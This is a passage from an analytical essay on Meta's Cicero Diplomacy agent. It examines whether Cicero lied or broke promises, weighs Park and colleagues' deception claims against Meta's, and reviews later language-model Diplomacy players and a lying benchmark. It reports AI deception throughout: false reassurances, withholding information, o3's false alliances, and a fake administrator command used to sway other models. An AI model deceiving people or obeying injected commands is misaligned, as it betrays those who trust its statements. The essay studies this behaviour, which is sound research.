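Cicero also needs a great deal of data specific to Diplomacy. Its dialogue model learned from 12.9 million messages, and Meta's researchers also had the orders from about 125,000 games. They used 256 graphics processors to train the dialogue model and 128 to train a model that predicts orders. SayCan's robots relied for their skills on 68,000 demonstrations, which people recorded by remote control over 11 months. ReAct's researchers adapted the same language model to each new task by writing one to six examples.

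With ReAct, an 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM trained on 3,000 successful attempts at answering questions outperformed a 62-billion-parameter version that had only seen examples in its prompt. But this training was optional for ReAct, whereas Cicero could not have worked without its Diplomacy data.

To compare moves, the planner also needs a simulator that computes the position resulting from each combination of orders. Self-play requires this on every turn of every training game. In Diplomacy, the rules determine the resulting position exactly. A salary negotiation has no comparable simulator, and it may not even be clear what counts as a final score.

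Finally, Cicero cannot plan a question or an explanation, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge, because its intents contain only orders. Suppose Cicero doesn't know whether Germany will support a French attack on Munich or the Ruhr. The most useful message might be a question to France. The dialogue model does ask questions, because people do, but the planner doesn't calculate how useful the answers would be.

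This limitation comes from the kind of intent Meta's researchers chose, not from having a separate planner. In He and colleagues' system, the manager could choose an act called "inquire", although the generator decided what to ask. The program rewarded for long conversations learned to use this act often. When it was the buyer, 42% of its messages were questions, compared with 30% for the other programs. In ReAct, looking for information is an ordinary action, and the search for the Bermuda Triangle was useful only for what the model learned.

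### What agents use now

Developers want general-purpose agents to handle tasks for which nobody has listed the legal moves or built a simulator. This is probably why the language model usually chooses the next step in these agents, as in ReAct. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026), a computer security paper, describes ReAct's cycle of thought, action and observation as a way to build autonomous agents that use search engines, code interpreters and other tools. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), a paper on industrial 3D printing, describes ReAct as a method in which the language model generates the policy for the next action. Neither paper surveys how common the method is.

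Tools can catch some of the mistakes that a separate planner might prevent. If an agent writes faulty code, for example, the interpreter may return an error and the model can try again. But code can run without errors and still do something the user didn't want. In an agent that follows ReAct without additional checks, the language model itself has to detect this, whereas Cicero has a separate estimate of how well each move serves its goal.

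## Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta made their main claim about Cicero's honesty in their *Science* paper of 22 November 2022. They wrote that dishonesty is common in Diplomacy, but that they had used the planner to control Cicero's dialogue "to be largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners".

Mike Lewis, one of the paper's authors, made a stronger claim on Twitter that month. He wrote that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" (attack an ally) and that all its messages corresponded to actions it planned at the time. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* also quotes his qualification that "sometimes it changes its mind".

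On 8 December the team answered questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official. Alexander Miller wrote that Cicero "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents", although it might not follow through on what it had discussed. Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion on the team, agreed that it had only lied "by accident". Goff said Cicero's messages matched its plans when it sent them, but it changed those plans later.

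Meta was more cautious in its announcement, where it did not call Cicero honest and acknowledged that Cicero sometimes wrote inconsistent messages. Screenshot's *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans* reports that early versions were outright deceptive and that the researchers added filters to make Cicero lie less.

To judge these claims, we need to separate several things that players might call dishonest. Suppose England promises to support France's attack on Burgundy and then marches into Picardy. England has broken its commitment, whatever the reason. The promise was also a lie if England already planned to enter Picardy when making it, but not if England meant to help and changed its mind after hearing from Germany.

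England could also promise nothing and keep quiet about Picardy, which is withholding. Or it could send France a cheerful message about their prospects against Germany, hoping France will leave Paris unguarded. Even if everything in that message were true, England would have misled France by omission.

Lewis, Miller and Goff denied that Cicero lied on purpose, but not that it broke commitments. The team deliberately built it to withhold information.

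### What the design secures

Cicero's planner passes the dialogue model the moves that Cicero actually plans to make. Cicero has no second, false plan to describe, which a person would need in order to lie about a move. If Cicero tells Italy that it will support a move to Bulgaria this turn, that order was normally in its plan when it wrote the message.

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. The filter meant to catch them had caught only 13 of 20 such messages in a test. Lewis's statement about "all its messages" was therefore too strong, even leaving aside cases where Cicero changed its plans after sending a message.

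The design also guarantees less than a listener might assume. Meta's project page shows Cicero, playing Germany, making peace with France. France agrees to leave Munich in the autumn if Cicero lets it have Liverpool and does not attack London. Cicero replies, "Ok. I can agree to those terms".

This agreement covers more than one turn, but the planner only chooses orders for the current one. Cicero fills in the next turn or two with a model that predicts what people write about, and it has no plan beyond that. Its promise about London may not have contradicted any plan, so we can't call it a lie on this evidence. But it is also hard to say that Cicero meant the promise, because it may have had no intention about London. This is an inference from what Bakhtin and colleagues put into the intents, and they don't discuss promises in these terms.

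The same goes for anything Cicero writes about its reasons, its feelings, what another player told it, or why it was slow to answer. Intents contain only orders, so the dialogue model fills in the rest with the kind of thing people write.

### How an honest message can still mislead

Cicero recomputes its plan after every message, and its earlier promises only weakly influence the new plan. A promise can therefore match Cicero's plan when Cicero makes it but no longer match two minutes later.

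A person in this position could warn their ally. Cicero has no step for doing so, and none of its filters check for old promises that have become false. Nothing in the paper suggests that the researchers wanted Cicero to leave allies uninformed when its plans changed. The omission looks like a side effect of building the planner and the message scheduler separately.

Even when Cicero writes to the ally again, it may have a reason not to correct what it said. Suppose it has dropped its support for France's attack on Burgundy and would gain if the attack failed. Telling France about the change would let France call off the attack, which would lower Cicero's expected score. The value filter could therefore remove the draft message that an honest player would send. Bakhtin and colleagues don't describe such a case, but the calculation they describe would produce it.

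Meta's researchers openly wanted Cicero to keep secrets. They compare Diplomacy to rock-paper-scissors, in which a player shouldn't honestly announce that they are about to play rock, and write that good communication "exercises discretion about the information revealed". But the value filter doesn't distinguish between a draft that gives nothing away and one that creates a false sense of security. If Cicero is about to attack Munich, both score better than a warning, and the reassuring draft may score highest.

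*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar difference in poker, between a player who fakes confidence with a bad hand and one who keeps the same face whatever the cards. It cites Cicero as an example of how a system can learn to hide information without an explicit model of its opponent. That may be true of the dialogue model, but not of the value filter, which predicts how each draft would change the recipient's orders.

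Cicero's separate conversations are another possible source of false promises. In the league, the machines handling them worked "wholly independently", and each ran the planner with its own random samples. The machine writing to England and the one writing to Germany could therefore have had different plans for the same fleet at the same moment. Each message would then match a plan, but at most one promise could come true. Bakhtin and colleagues mention only that messages could be slightly out of date, so the possibility of conflicting plans is also an inference.

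Researchers can prevent broken promises by making agreements binding, as Kramár and colleagues did for programs that negotiated through formal contracts rather than ordinary language. Cicero played by the normal rules, which allow players to break any promise.

### Did Cicero plan to betray England?

Park, Goldstein and colleagues made the best-known challenge to Meta's claims in *AI Deception* (2023), which the journal *Patterns* published in May 2024. They read transcripts that Meta had released from Cicero's games and concluded that Cicero had become "an expert liar" despite its developers' efforts. They give four examples as evidence, two of them from a single game in which Cicero played France.

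In the most serious example, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that the two of them were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that Cicero can't have just changed its mind, because it had already planned the attack with Germany when it offered England protection.

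The order of events is good evidence against a single change of plan, but it doesn't show what Cicero was planning when it wrote to England. Despite an agreement with Germany, the planner could have dropped the attack after a message from England and returned to it after another from Germany. In that case the plan changed twice, and each message was accurate when Cicero sent it.

Cicero may also have planned the attack all along, and the dialogue model may have written a reassurance that contradicted the plan. People who are about to attack often write such reassurances, and the filter missed about a third of contradictions in its test. The message would then have been false when Cicero sent it, which is as close to a lie as Cicero's design allows.

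A third possibility is that Cicero planned to attack on a later turn. In that case, its offer to England might have matched its orders for the current turn but still been misleading because it left out the planned attack.

None of these explanations requires Cicero to have planned "to build a fake alliance", as Park and colleagues put it. The planner compares orders for one turn and does not work out how gaining England's trust now would help with an attack later. But within a single turn, if Cicero already intended to attack, the value filter could have favoured a reassuring draft because it made England less likely to defend itself. This would be a small planned deception, even though nobody had designed the filter to deceive.

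We can't distinguish between these possibilities from transcripts, which contain only messages and orders. We would also need the intent behind the message to England, the intents behind the messages to Germany before and after it, and the value filter's scores for the drafts. If the attack was in the intent when Cicero offered protection, Goff's account is wrong for this case. If the filter also rejected a more candid draft, Park and colleagues' description becomes much more plausible.

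If nobody kept those records, researchers could still reconstruct the position and conversations and run Cicero from that point many times, since Meta released its code and models. This would show how often Cicero offers to protect a player it plans to attack, though not exactly what happened in the original game, because Cicero makes some choices at random.

### The broken agreements

In the same game, Cicero also agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, an area both sides promise to keep their units out of. Soon afterwards, it proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia after making a non-aggression agreement with its human player. Haydn Belfield posted that exchange on Twitter in November 2022.

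Park and colleagues classify these cases as betrayal rather than premeditated deception, and the cases clearly show Cicero going back on its word. A change of plan is the simplest explanation. Cicero's design also handles non-aggression agreements worse than any other kind of promise, because they are meant to last. When the planner chooses moves on a later turn, it doesn't calculate how much trust Cicero would lose by breaking such an agreement. The intents for the turn when Cicero made the agreement, and for the turn after, would show whether it was already planning to attack Russia.

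The Russian player asked why Cicero had attacked. Cicero answered that "to be honest", it had thought Russia would take some guaranteed gains in Turkey and then stab Cicero. This might have been true, since the planner does forecast other players' moves, and we could check the answer against its forecast for Russia. But the dialogue model did not receive the reasons behind that forecast, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that intents can't control explanations. The model wrote what a player in this position might say, so if the explanation was accurate, that was largely luck.

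These cases show that Cicero did attack allies, but Lewis had not quite claimed otherwise. Park and colleagues interpret his words "never intentionally backstab" as a promise not to attack allies. His full sentence was about whether Cicero's messages matched its plans at the time, and he had also written that it sometimes changed its mind. Still, readers could easily have taken the phrase to rule out attacks like the one on Russia, which Cicero certainly chose to make.

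### The message about a girlfriend

An example of the third kind of case came when Cicero's computers stopped working for ten minutes during a game. A player asked where Cicero had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Emily Dinan, another member of the team, posted the exchange on Twitter as a joke. Miller later told a similar story in which the filters may have caused the silence by rejecting every reply.

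Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie and suggest that it may have helped by making the player trust Cicero more. The statement was false, and it would have encouraged the player to believe that Cicero was a person. But it almost certainly came from imitation. The dialogue model had learned from people who had phones and girlfriends, the intent contained nothing about Cicero's absence, and the researchers had tried to block messages about personal life.

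Only Cicero's value filter could have selected the excuse for its effect. The filter's scores would show whether it was active then and whether the excuse scored better than the alternatives. Even if it selected the excuse, the filter would have been responding to a small predicted change in the other player's orders, and nothing in Cicero represented the fact that it had no girlfriend.

### Had Cicero learned to deceive?

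When the *Patterns* paper came out, Peter Park told Courthouse News that Cicero had "learned to be a master of deception" and had systematically deceived the human players. The examples show that Cicero misled people, but not how often. It sent 5,277 messages in its 40 league games, and Park and colleagues did not estimate what share were deceptive. They note that Cicero won by a wide margin in the game with the North Sea attack, but it might have won without deceiving anyone.

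Cicero's training also makes it less likely that it learned to deceive. Its reinforcement learning used games without messages, so it never received a reward for a successful lie. The dialogue model learned by imitating people, some of whom were lying, and the method for labelling their messages with intents was meant to stop the model from learning to lie too.

Park and colleagues describe this effort as training Cicero on a "truthful" subset of the data. More precisely, Meta's researchers used that subset to train the model that produced the labels. They trained the dialogue model on nearly all the messages. Cicero's score could influence its wording only during play, through the choice of intents and the value filter.

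In a statement to the news agency AFP, Meta did not contest the claim about deception. It called Cicero "purely a research project", with models trained only to play Diplomacy, and said it had no plans to use the research in its products, according to Philstar's *AI systems are already deceiving us* (2024). The statement did not address whether Meta's researchers had described Cicero accurately. Their own explanation, that Cicero changed its mind, dates from 2022, before Park and colleagues wrote their paper. It explains the broken agreements well and may explain the attack on England, but it does not explain the claim about a girlfriend.

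### How often did it break its word?

Wongkamjan and colleagues counted broken commitments, which Park and colleagues did not, in 24 games they ran between people and copies of Cicero. They used software to find messages in which a player committed to a move, either by announcing it or by agreeing to a suggestion. They counted the commitment as broken if the move was missing from the player's final orders.

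| Sender | Recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | People | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |
| People | Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| People | People | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

People broke commitments in a larger share of their messages than Cicero did, whoever they were writing to. But Cicero wrote about twice as many messages per game as a person did. On average, each copy of Cicero broke 1.3 commitments per game and each person broke 1.4. Cicero was therefore about as reliable as the people it played, and we can't tell from these numbers whether it was more reliable. The best measure would be the share of commitments that each side broke, which would require counting all the commitments they made.

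The software also made many mistakes. In a sample the researchers checked, only 51% of the broken commitments the software had flagged were real, and it had missed 29% of the real ones. The comparison between people and Cicero is still valid if the errors affected both equally, but they may not have, because Cicero and people write differently.

These figures count broken commitments, not lies, because the method compares messages only with the final orders. In an example from Wongkamjan and colleagues, Germany agrees to move to Sweden, then goes to Denmark to defend itself against France without telling England. Germany may have been sincere when it agreed, but this still counts as a broken commitment. The researchers defend this choice because England still ends up with a false belief and might waste a turn supporting a move that never comes.

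This choice matters a great deal for Cicero because its developers admitted that it changed plans without announcing it. A low count supports the claim that it was "largely honest", but doesn't show whether the remaining cases were accidents. Because the method looks for specific moves, it can also miss serious deceptions such as a false promise of an alliance, and it would probably have missed Cicero's offer to protect England.

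Wongkamjan and colleagues logged Cicero's intents in these games to measure persuasion, but the logs could also help separate lies from changes of mind. Cicero broke 53 commitments to people, which is few enough for someone to check each one by hand. If the promised move was in Cicero's intent when it sent the message, it changed its plan later. Otherwise, the message was false from the start.

The people in these games thought Cicero was much less honest than the broken commitments suggest. They marked 14.4% of its messages to them as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But they were bad at spotting lies. Players also marked their own lies, and recipients recognised only five of the 45 that people told each other. They suspected 162 messages from other people in total, so about 97% of those suspicions were wrong. Their suspicions of Cicero are therefore better evidence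 of how its messages came across than of whether they were true.

People lied to Cicero 273 times. Wongkamjan and colleagues report this as 3.7% of all the messages people sent, compared with 0.6% for lies to other people. This comparison exaggerates the difference because people wrote to Cicero more than twice as often as to each other. People lied in 5.3% of their messages to Cicero and 2.0% of their messages to each other.

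The researchers measured deliberate lies only in people, because Cicero could not mark its own. USC Viterbi nevertheless wrote in its summary of the study that people "lead the way in lying". Jonathan May, who co-wrote the study, told USC Viterbi that Cicero's messages repeat what players have said before and are "not reflective of what it's actually doing". If he were right, Cicero would be careless about the truth rather than deceitful. But Cicero rarely broke its commitments, which suggests that its messages reflected its actions better than he implies, at least when they named a move.

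### Not telling players that they faced a machine

The question of honesty also applies to Meta's researchers, who entered Cicero in the league without telling its opponents that they were playing against a program. The website notified its users that it took part in AI research and that some types of game included AI players, but nobody told the participants that this applied to their games.

Bakhtin and colleagues give two reasons for not telling players about the program. They wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person, which they could only test if players didn't know. They also expected disclosure to make the results unfair, because players would try to identify the program and treat it differently.

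The later study, in which players knew that a program was taking part, supports this second reason. People lied to Cicero at more than twice the rate they lied to each other. If league players had done the same, Cicero's score would have reflected their attitude to machines as well as its own ability. But the study also shows that researchers can learn a lot about Cicero while telling people that a program is playing.

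After the experiment, the team told all the participants about Cicero, gave them ways to contact the researchers and asked for permission to publish their conversations. The players could refuse publication, but they had already taken part, some of them in a tournament that Cicero won. The team presumably considered the risks small because the players expected to be misled during the game. They expected false promises about Burgundy, but it is less clear that they expected to be misled about the identity of the other players.

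Cicero's message about being on the phone with a girlfriend looks worse because the researchers had not told the other players that it was a program. The message was false and implied that Cicero was a person. The researchers hadn't intended this, but putting a model that imitates people into a game without telling the other players created that risk.

An experiment on Reddit shows how strongly people can object to this kind of research. For four months from November 2024, a University of Zurich team used dozens of accounts to post AI-generated comments in a debating forum, to test whether they could change people's minds. The forum's moderators didn't know about it. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, called the comments "unrequested and undisclosed" and thought there was a great deal wrong with the project. Cicero's researchers had the site's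 permission, the site had a general notice, and the stakes were limited to a game. But neither team told individual participants that they were dealing with a machine, because telling them could have changed the result.

Bakhtin and colleagues seem to have thought disclosure mattered outside research. When they discuss how others might use such technology to manipulate people, they mention laws that require bots to identify themselves in commercial or political settings. Park and colleagues recommend laws requiring companies to distinguish AI systems clearly from people.

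### Does deception require an intention?

Traditionally, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false but wants the listener to believe. Cicero's developers relied on something like this definition when they denied that Cicero lied intentionally. Park and colleagues define deception more broadly, as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some goal other than being truthful. They chose this definition to avoid deciding whether an AI system has beliefs or intentions. They argue that what matters for safety is whether the system's behavior would count as deceptive in a person.

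There is a good argument for this approach. England loses the North Sea whether Cicero lied or changed its plan, and a developer could excuse almost any harmful system by saying it has no intentions. But behavior is weaker evidence of intent in Cicero than in a person. If a human player arranged an attack with Germany, promised to protect England and then attacked England, we would infer that they had planned it, because people can keep a plan in mind through several conversations. Cicero may have formed a new plan after each message, so the same sequence need not have been planned.

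Their definition also depends on causes, because it requires the false beliefs to be systematic and to serve some other goal, which excludes coincidences and simple errors. For Cicero, the question is whether it sent a misleading message because the message would mislead. For most of its messages it probably did not, because the dialogue model would have written much the same thing whatever the effect on Cicero's score. It did when the value filter rejected a candid draft in favour of a reassuring one. On this definition, Cicero could deceive people without lying, and it did so most systematically by withholding information.

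Cicero is in some ways an easier case than a chatbot. Park and colleagues discuss functionalism, the view that a belief or goal is whatever plays the right role in producing behavior. On that view, Cicero's forecasts work somewhat like beliefs, its value function provides a goal, and its planned orders are a reasonable candidate for an intention. Researchers with the logs can read all of these directly, so even the traditional definition is usable for statements about the current turn. It doesn't work for promises about next year or claims about having a girlfriend, because Cicero has nothing resembling a belief about either.

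The more recent survey *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (2025) also formally defines deception without relying on intention, using signalling theory, which biologists use to study deception in animals. It argues that systems with enough capability and incentive will inevitably deceive when circumstances trigger it. Cicero partly fits this pattern, since it had an incentive to win and did mislead people. But its developers kept most of that incentive away from the model that wrote the messages, and Cicero broke its word about as often as its human opponents did.

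How to prevent a false belief also depends on its cause. A better check against the plan would catch more messages that are false when Cicero sends them, but not a promise that becomes false two minutes later. To correct the belief left by such a promise, Cicero would need to track its promises and tell the other player when it decided to break one. The value filter would also have to let that message through.

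## How do language models that plan for themselves play Diplomacy?

Since 2024, several teams have had language models choose their own moves in Diplomacy, with no separate planner to compare the options. These players are now competitive with other programs, including Cicero. We know much less about how they would do against people, because none of these teams tested that.

### Setting up a general-purpose model

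To play Diplomacy, a language model needs a program that describes the board in text and turns the model's replies into orders. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes such a program, called a harness, which works with ordinary chat models that have had no special training in the game.

If the model plays Italy and has an army in Venice, the harness lists the neighbouring provinces, the nearest foreign units and supply centres, the shortest routes to them and the army's legal moves. The model also receives its current goals, a rating of its relationship with each player from "enemy" to "ally", and a private diary it has written during the game.

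In the main tests, each turn began with three rounds of messages, which the models could send privately or to everyone. Each model then wrote a diary summary of what it had agreed to, what it meant to do and whether it would keep its agreements. The researchers warned it that it would not see the full conversation when it chose its orders, so anything it left out could be lost. The model then reasoned in writing about its moves and listed its orders. If it took longer than 30 seconds or wrote something unusable, the software running the game tried again and, if that failed, ordered the units to hold.

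In these systems, a single language model does the work that Cicero divides among seven kinds of model. The harness calculates routes, but it doesn't estimate which move is best or check whether the messages match the orders.

### Goals and memories instead of a planner

Simply asking a model to play did not work well at first. In *Richelieu*, Guan, Kong and colleagues (2024) put OpenAI's GPT-4 into games against Cicero, and without extra help it won 0.4% of the time. They then had it work through a series of written steps each turn, and called the result Richelieu.

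Richelieu first writes down who its friends and enemies seem to be. It then sets itself a goal, such as stopping a distant country from growing too strong, and checks its memory for how well its goals worked out in similar positions. When it negotiates, it answers a list of questions, including whether the other player is lying and whether it needs to deceive them. Richelieu filled its memory by playing against copies of itself, so it needed no human games.

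The researchers added these parts one at a time, in games with three copies of Richelieu and four of Cicero. Assessing the other players raised Richelieu's win rate to 0.7%, and setting goals raised it to 3.3%. The negotiation questions brought it to 3.8%, the memory to 5.2% and the experience from self-play to 6.7%. Setting goals helped much more than the negotiation questions did, although the order of the additions may have affected the size of each gain. Planning also seems to contribute more than dialogue to Cicero's performance.

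The Ciceros in these games each won 6.1% of the time. With four Richelieus and three Ciceros, each Richelieu won 6.8% of the time and each Cicero 6.0%. Guan and colleagues typically played 1,000 games per comparison, so differences this small could easily be chance. Copies of Richelieu may also have cooperated more easily with each other than with Cicero. The results suggest that the two were about equally strong, which is still a big change from plain GPT-4.

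### Training the planner's work into the model

In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to choose good orders directly. Their program plays only no-press Diplomacy, so it never negotiates.

DipLLM chooses orders for one unit at a time. A player with ten units and 26 legal orders for each has 26¹⁰ possible combinations, or about 141 trillion. DipLLM instead makes ten choices from 26 options, and each choice takes the earlier ones into account. For D units in position s, the probability of a full set of orders is

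π(a₁, …, a_D | s) = π(a₁ | s) × π(a₂ | s, a₁) × … × π(a_D | s, a₁, …, a_{D−1}).

The second unit can therefore support the attack that the model has just ordered for the first.

The researchers produced the training data by having DipNet, the 2019 imitation program, play games. They used piKL, the planning method that Cicero's planner builds on, to estimate how good the possible orders were. They then trained DipLLM to write those orders, giving more weight to the ones with higher estimates. DipLLM does not use a planner during play.

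DipLLM needed both its training and its method of choosing orders one at a time. A single DipLLM scored 29.4% against six copies of DipNet. Without the training it scored 9.9%, and a version trained to choose all its orders at once scored 0.8%.

In games among several programs, DipLLM averaged 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%, but neither could search for better moves during play, so Cicero lacked the planning that makes it strong. When one DipLLM played against six Ciceros that could search, it still won more than one game in seven, while taking 10–20% of Cicero's time per turn. This is a good result because copies of the same program often coordinate well with each other. However, Cicero could not talk in either set of games.

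### How well do untrained models play?

Duffy and colleagues tested models without any training on Diplomacy. Each played France in 20 games with negotiation, against six copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly small model with 24 billion parameters. The games lasted until 1925 at the latest. A model's score was

the last year it survived + its supply centres + the number of years left if it won outright.

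If years are counted from 1900, a model that reached 1925 with 14 centres would score 25 + 14 = 39, and one that won with 18 centres in 1915 would score 25 + 18 + 10 = 53.

OpenAI's o3 had the highest average score, 41.2, followed by the Chinese model Kimi-K2 with 40.6 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with 39.5. The margins of error were about 3 points, so we can't tell which of the three was best. The smallest model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, scored 29.4.

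Even good models made basic mistakes. The game software rejected 6% to 14% of their orders, and many models left their units holding in place for much of the game. Better instructions helped a great deal. Devstral-Small won three of ten games as France, then nine of ten with a prompt stating that holding never wins and that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards".

Alex Duffy, who led the project, reports in Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* that an aggressive prompt also turned GPT-5 from an easy victim into a strong player. Claude Sonnet 4 did best among the models with basic prompts. A model's score therefore depends partly on the quality of its prompt.

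Duffy and colleagues also tested whether friendly relations held o3 back, since other players tended to be friendly toward it even when it was winning. They had it play without messages, and its lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 to 3.1 points. They suggest that o3 tended not to take territory from its allies. This is possible, but the 0.65-point figure is so uncertain that the increase could be due to chance.

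### Did the models keep their promises?

To measure honesty, the researchers had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, find promises in the messages of four models playing France. A second copy of GPT-4o then judged whether France's orders that turn kept each promise. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises, Kimi-K2 broke 51%, and the other two models fell in between.

Broken commitments made up only 0.8% of Cicero's messages to people, but we can't compare this with the other figure because that one is a share of promises, and GPT-4o counted even suggestions beginning with "Let's" as promises.

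The type of promise made a large difference:

| Share of promises broken | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral-Small | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying out of a conflict | 10% | 25% | 23% | 30% |
| Not attacking, or protecting someone | 19% | 34% | 29% | 49% |
| Attacking together | 60% | 62% | 78% | 62% |
| Supporting another player | 66% | 74% | 76% | 72% |

Duffy and colleagues take this as a sign that the models understood which promises would disadvantage them most if kept. But incompetence could explain much of the pattern. A player can usually stay neutral by doing nothing, but supporting an ally requires exactly the right order. The harness didn't list the possible supports for other players' units, so the models had to work these out themselves. Mistral-Small, the weakest player of the four, broke the largest share of its promises to support others or attack together, as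 we would expect if it often failed to write the right orders.

Promises to leave another player alone are better evidence about honesty, because breaking one usually takes a deliberate attack. Kimi-K2 broke such promises more than two and a half times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The test covered only eight games per model. To check GPT-4o's judgements, the researchers ran it three times on 50 messages, and the answers agreed 84% of the time. This shows how consistent GPT-4o was, but all three runs could make the same mistake.

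### What the private notes can reveal

The models' diaries can help show whether a broken promise was a lie, which orders alone can't. In autumn 1906 of one game, Kimi-K2, playing France, threatened Italy with war unless it pulled back two armies. In return, France offered to move an army to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarised zone. Italy did everything France had asked, but France invaded in spring 1908. In its diary, France described the army in Tuscany as "positioned to threaten Italy" and able to move on to Rome.

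The diary shows that France attacked on purpose, but not that it was already planning the attack in 1906. To show that France lied, we would need a note that contradicts the promise and was written before it or at the same time. The harness prompts the model for its diary summary after the negotiation, so a model that writes "I agreed to support Italy but won't" may have decided this only after making the promise. Cicero's intents would be better evidence because each one comes before its message.

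*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) offers a more systematic way to read such notes, using simpler games in which models announce an action and then choose what to do. It covers nine models and 20,428 cases in which a model departed from its announcement. A language model scores the reasoning in each case from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the reasoning never mentions the announcement, and a 3 means it describes the departure neutrally, for example as a change of mind. A 4 requires a word such as "lie" or "betray", and a 5 requires strategic thinking, such as noting that nobody will see what the model does.

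This scale separates forgotten promises from knowingly broken ones. But a model may knowingly break a promise that it didn't plan to break when making it, so even a score of 5 doesn't prove that the model lied.

### Did deceit help them win?

The best-known claims about lying come from games that Duffy and colleagues at Every, a company with a technology newsletter, broadcast online in June 2025. Every's *AI Diplomacy* lists 18 models, with seven playing in each game. The models played only against each other and could send up to five messages per negotiation phase. Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You* (2025) mentions dozens of games lasting up to 36 hours.

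The newsletter Every said the most successful models had "learned to lie, deceive, and betray their fellow players". According to its audio version on ElevenReader, o3 kept up false alliances for dozens of turns before attacking. The launch post on Product Hunt's *AI Diplomacy* page said Claude 4 Opus "refused to betray anyone—even when losing".

These stories don't include a count of lies or a comparison of how often honest and dishonest players won. *The Secret Agenda* (2025), a research paper on lying by language models, also describes the project as "not a study". The stories most clearly show that two models in the same game can behave very differently. Both o3 and Claude 4 Opus planned their own moves, so the lack of a separate planner can't explain why one lied so much more than the other.

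The later measurements provide little evidence that breaking promises wins games. Kimi-K2 broke the most promises and Gemini 2.5 Flash the fewest, but their average scores were only about one point apart. Four models are too few to rule out a connection, and none of these studies tested the same model with and without permission to lie.

Duffy and colleagues tested what happens when a model has instructions to deceive. Mistral-Small played every power except Turkey, and each of these powers started out considering Turkey an enemy. The model playing Turkey had one round of negotiation to improve these relationships using a particular method. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than reason or appeals to fairness and empathy. A fake administrator's command telling the recipient to obey Turkey worked about as often as the best of these methods, but shifted relationships more than twice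 as far.

The researchers measured how Mistral-Small rated its relationship with Turkey, not whether it then helped Turkey on the board. Still, the fake command works much like Russia's false message of thanks to England. Cicero's planner partly protects it against such tricks, but in the harness the only safeguard is the judgement of the model that has just read the message.

### A game that requires lying

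Newer models can carry out much more elaborate deceptions. For *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) had language models play 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower. A good team tries to find and execute a hidden Demon before it kills them all, while the Demon's evil teammates know who it is and have to mislead everyone else. In each game, one model played the whole good team and another played the whole evil team.

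GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did best. It would win about 92% of its games against Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. In one game, the Demon was posing as an investigator, and an evil teammate privately suggested that the Demon accuse the teammate of being evil. The good team executed the teammate, discovered that the accusation was true, and trusted the Demon from then on. Evil won the game.

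In this case, the deception was clearly planned, because the players discussed it beforehand. It also benefited them over several rounds, whereas Cicero's planner considers only the current turn. But evil players have to lie in this game, while Diplomacy players can try to win without breaking a promise. The results therefore show how well the models can deceive, not how often they would choose to.

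### Can we rank them against Cicero?

The studies differ in almost everything that affects a score:

| | Could players talk? | Opponents | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero's league | Yes | People | Share of squared centres |
| Guan and colleagues | Yes, with some silent games | Cicero and other programs | Wins |
| Xu and colleagues | No | Cicero and other programs | Share of squared centres, and wins |
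| Duffy and colleagues | Yes, with some silent games | Copies of Devstral-Small | Years survived plus centres |
| Every | Yes | Other language models | Who won |

We can't compare o3's 41.2 points with Cicero's 25.8% in the league, even roughly, because six copies of a small language model make different mistakes from six people and might also be much easier to persuade. Results against one set of opponents can be misleading, as DORA showed when it did badly with unfamiliar partners. A language model that cooperates well with other language models could also do badly with people, although its training on human writing might help.

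Among agents whose language model does its own planning, only Richelieu has both talked and competed with Cicero, and it used GPT-4. Models improved so much at Clocktower just between February and September 2026 that the Diplomacy results from 2024 and 2025 probably understate what current models can do.

A system no longer needs a separate planner during play to choose competent moves in Diplomacy. It can write down goals and learn from past games, as Richelieu does, or learn from a planner in advance, as DipLLM does. Large general-purpose models can also play reasonably well without either method if given a good description of the board.

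We can learn less from this comparison about which arrangement is more honest. Cicero's developers tried to keep its messages in line with its plans, while Richelieu is prompted to consider whether deception is necessary. Duffy and colleagues ask the model in their prompt whether it intends to keep its agreements, which may suggest breaking them. A fair test would give both kinds of player the same instructions about honesty and check their promises in the same way.

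## Was Cicero a tool or an agent?

Taken as a whole, Cicero was an agent. It chose its orders and sent its messages to raise its own score, without waiting for a person to approve them. But the dialogue model that wrote those messages had no such goal, and the planner could have advised a human player instead. After Meta announced Cicero, some people saw a harmless text predictor being used to speak for a system that was trying to win. Others saw a promising way to keep an AI's goal in one place where people could read it, and others saw just a clever program for a board game.

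### Advice or action

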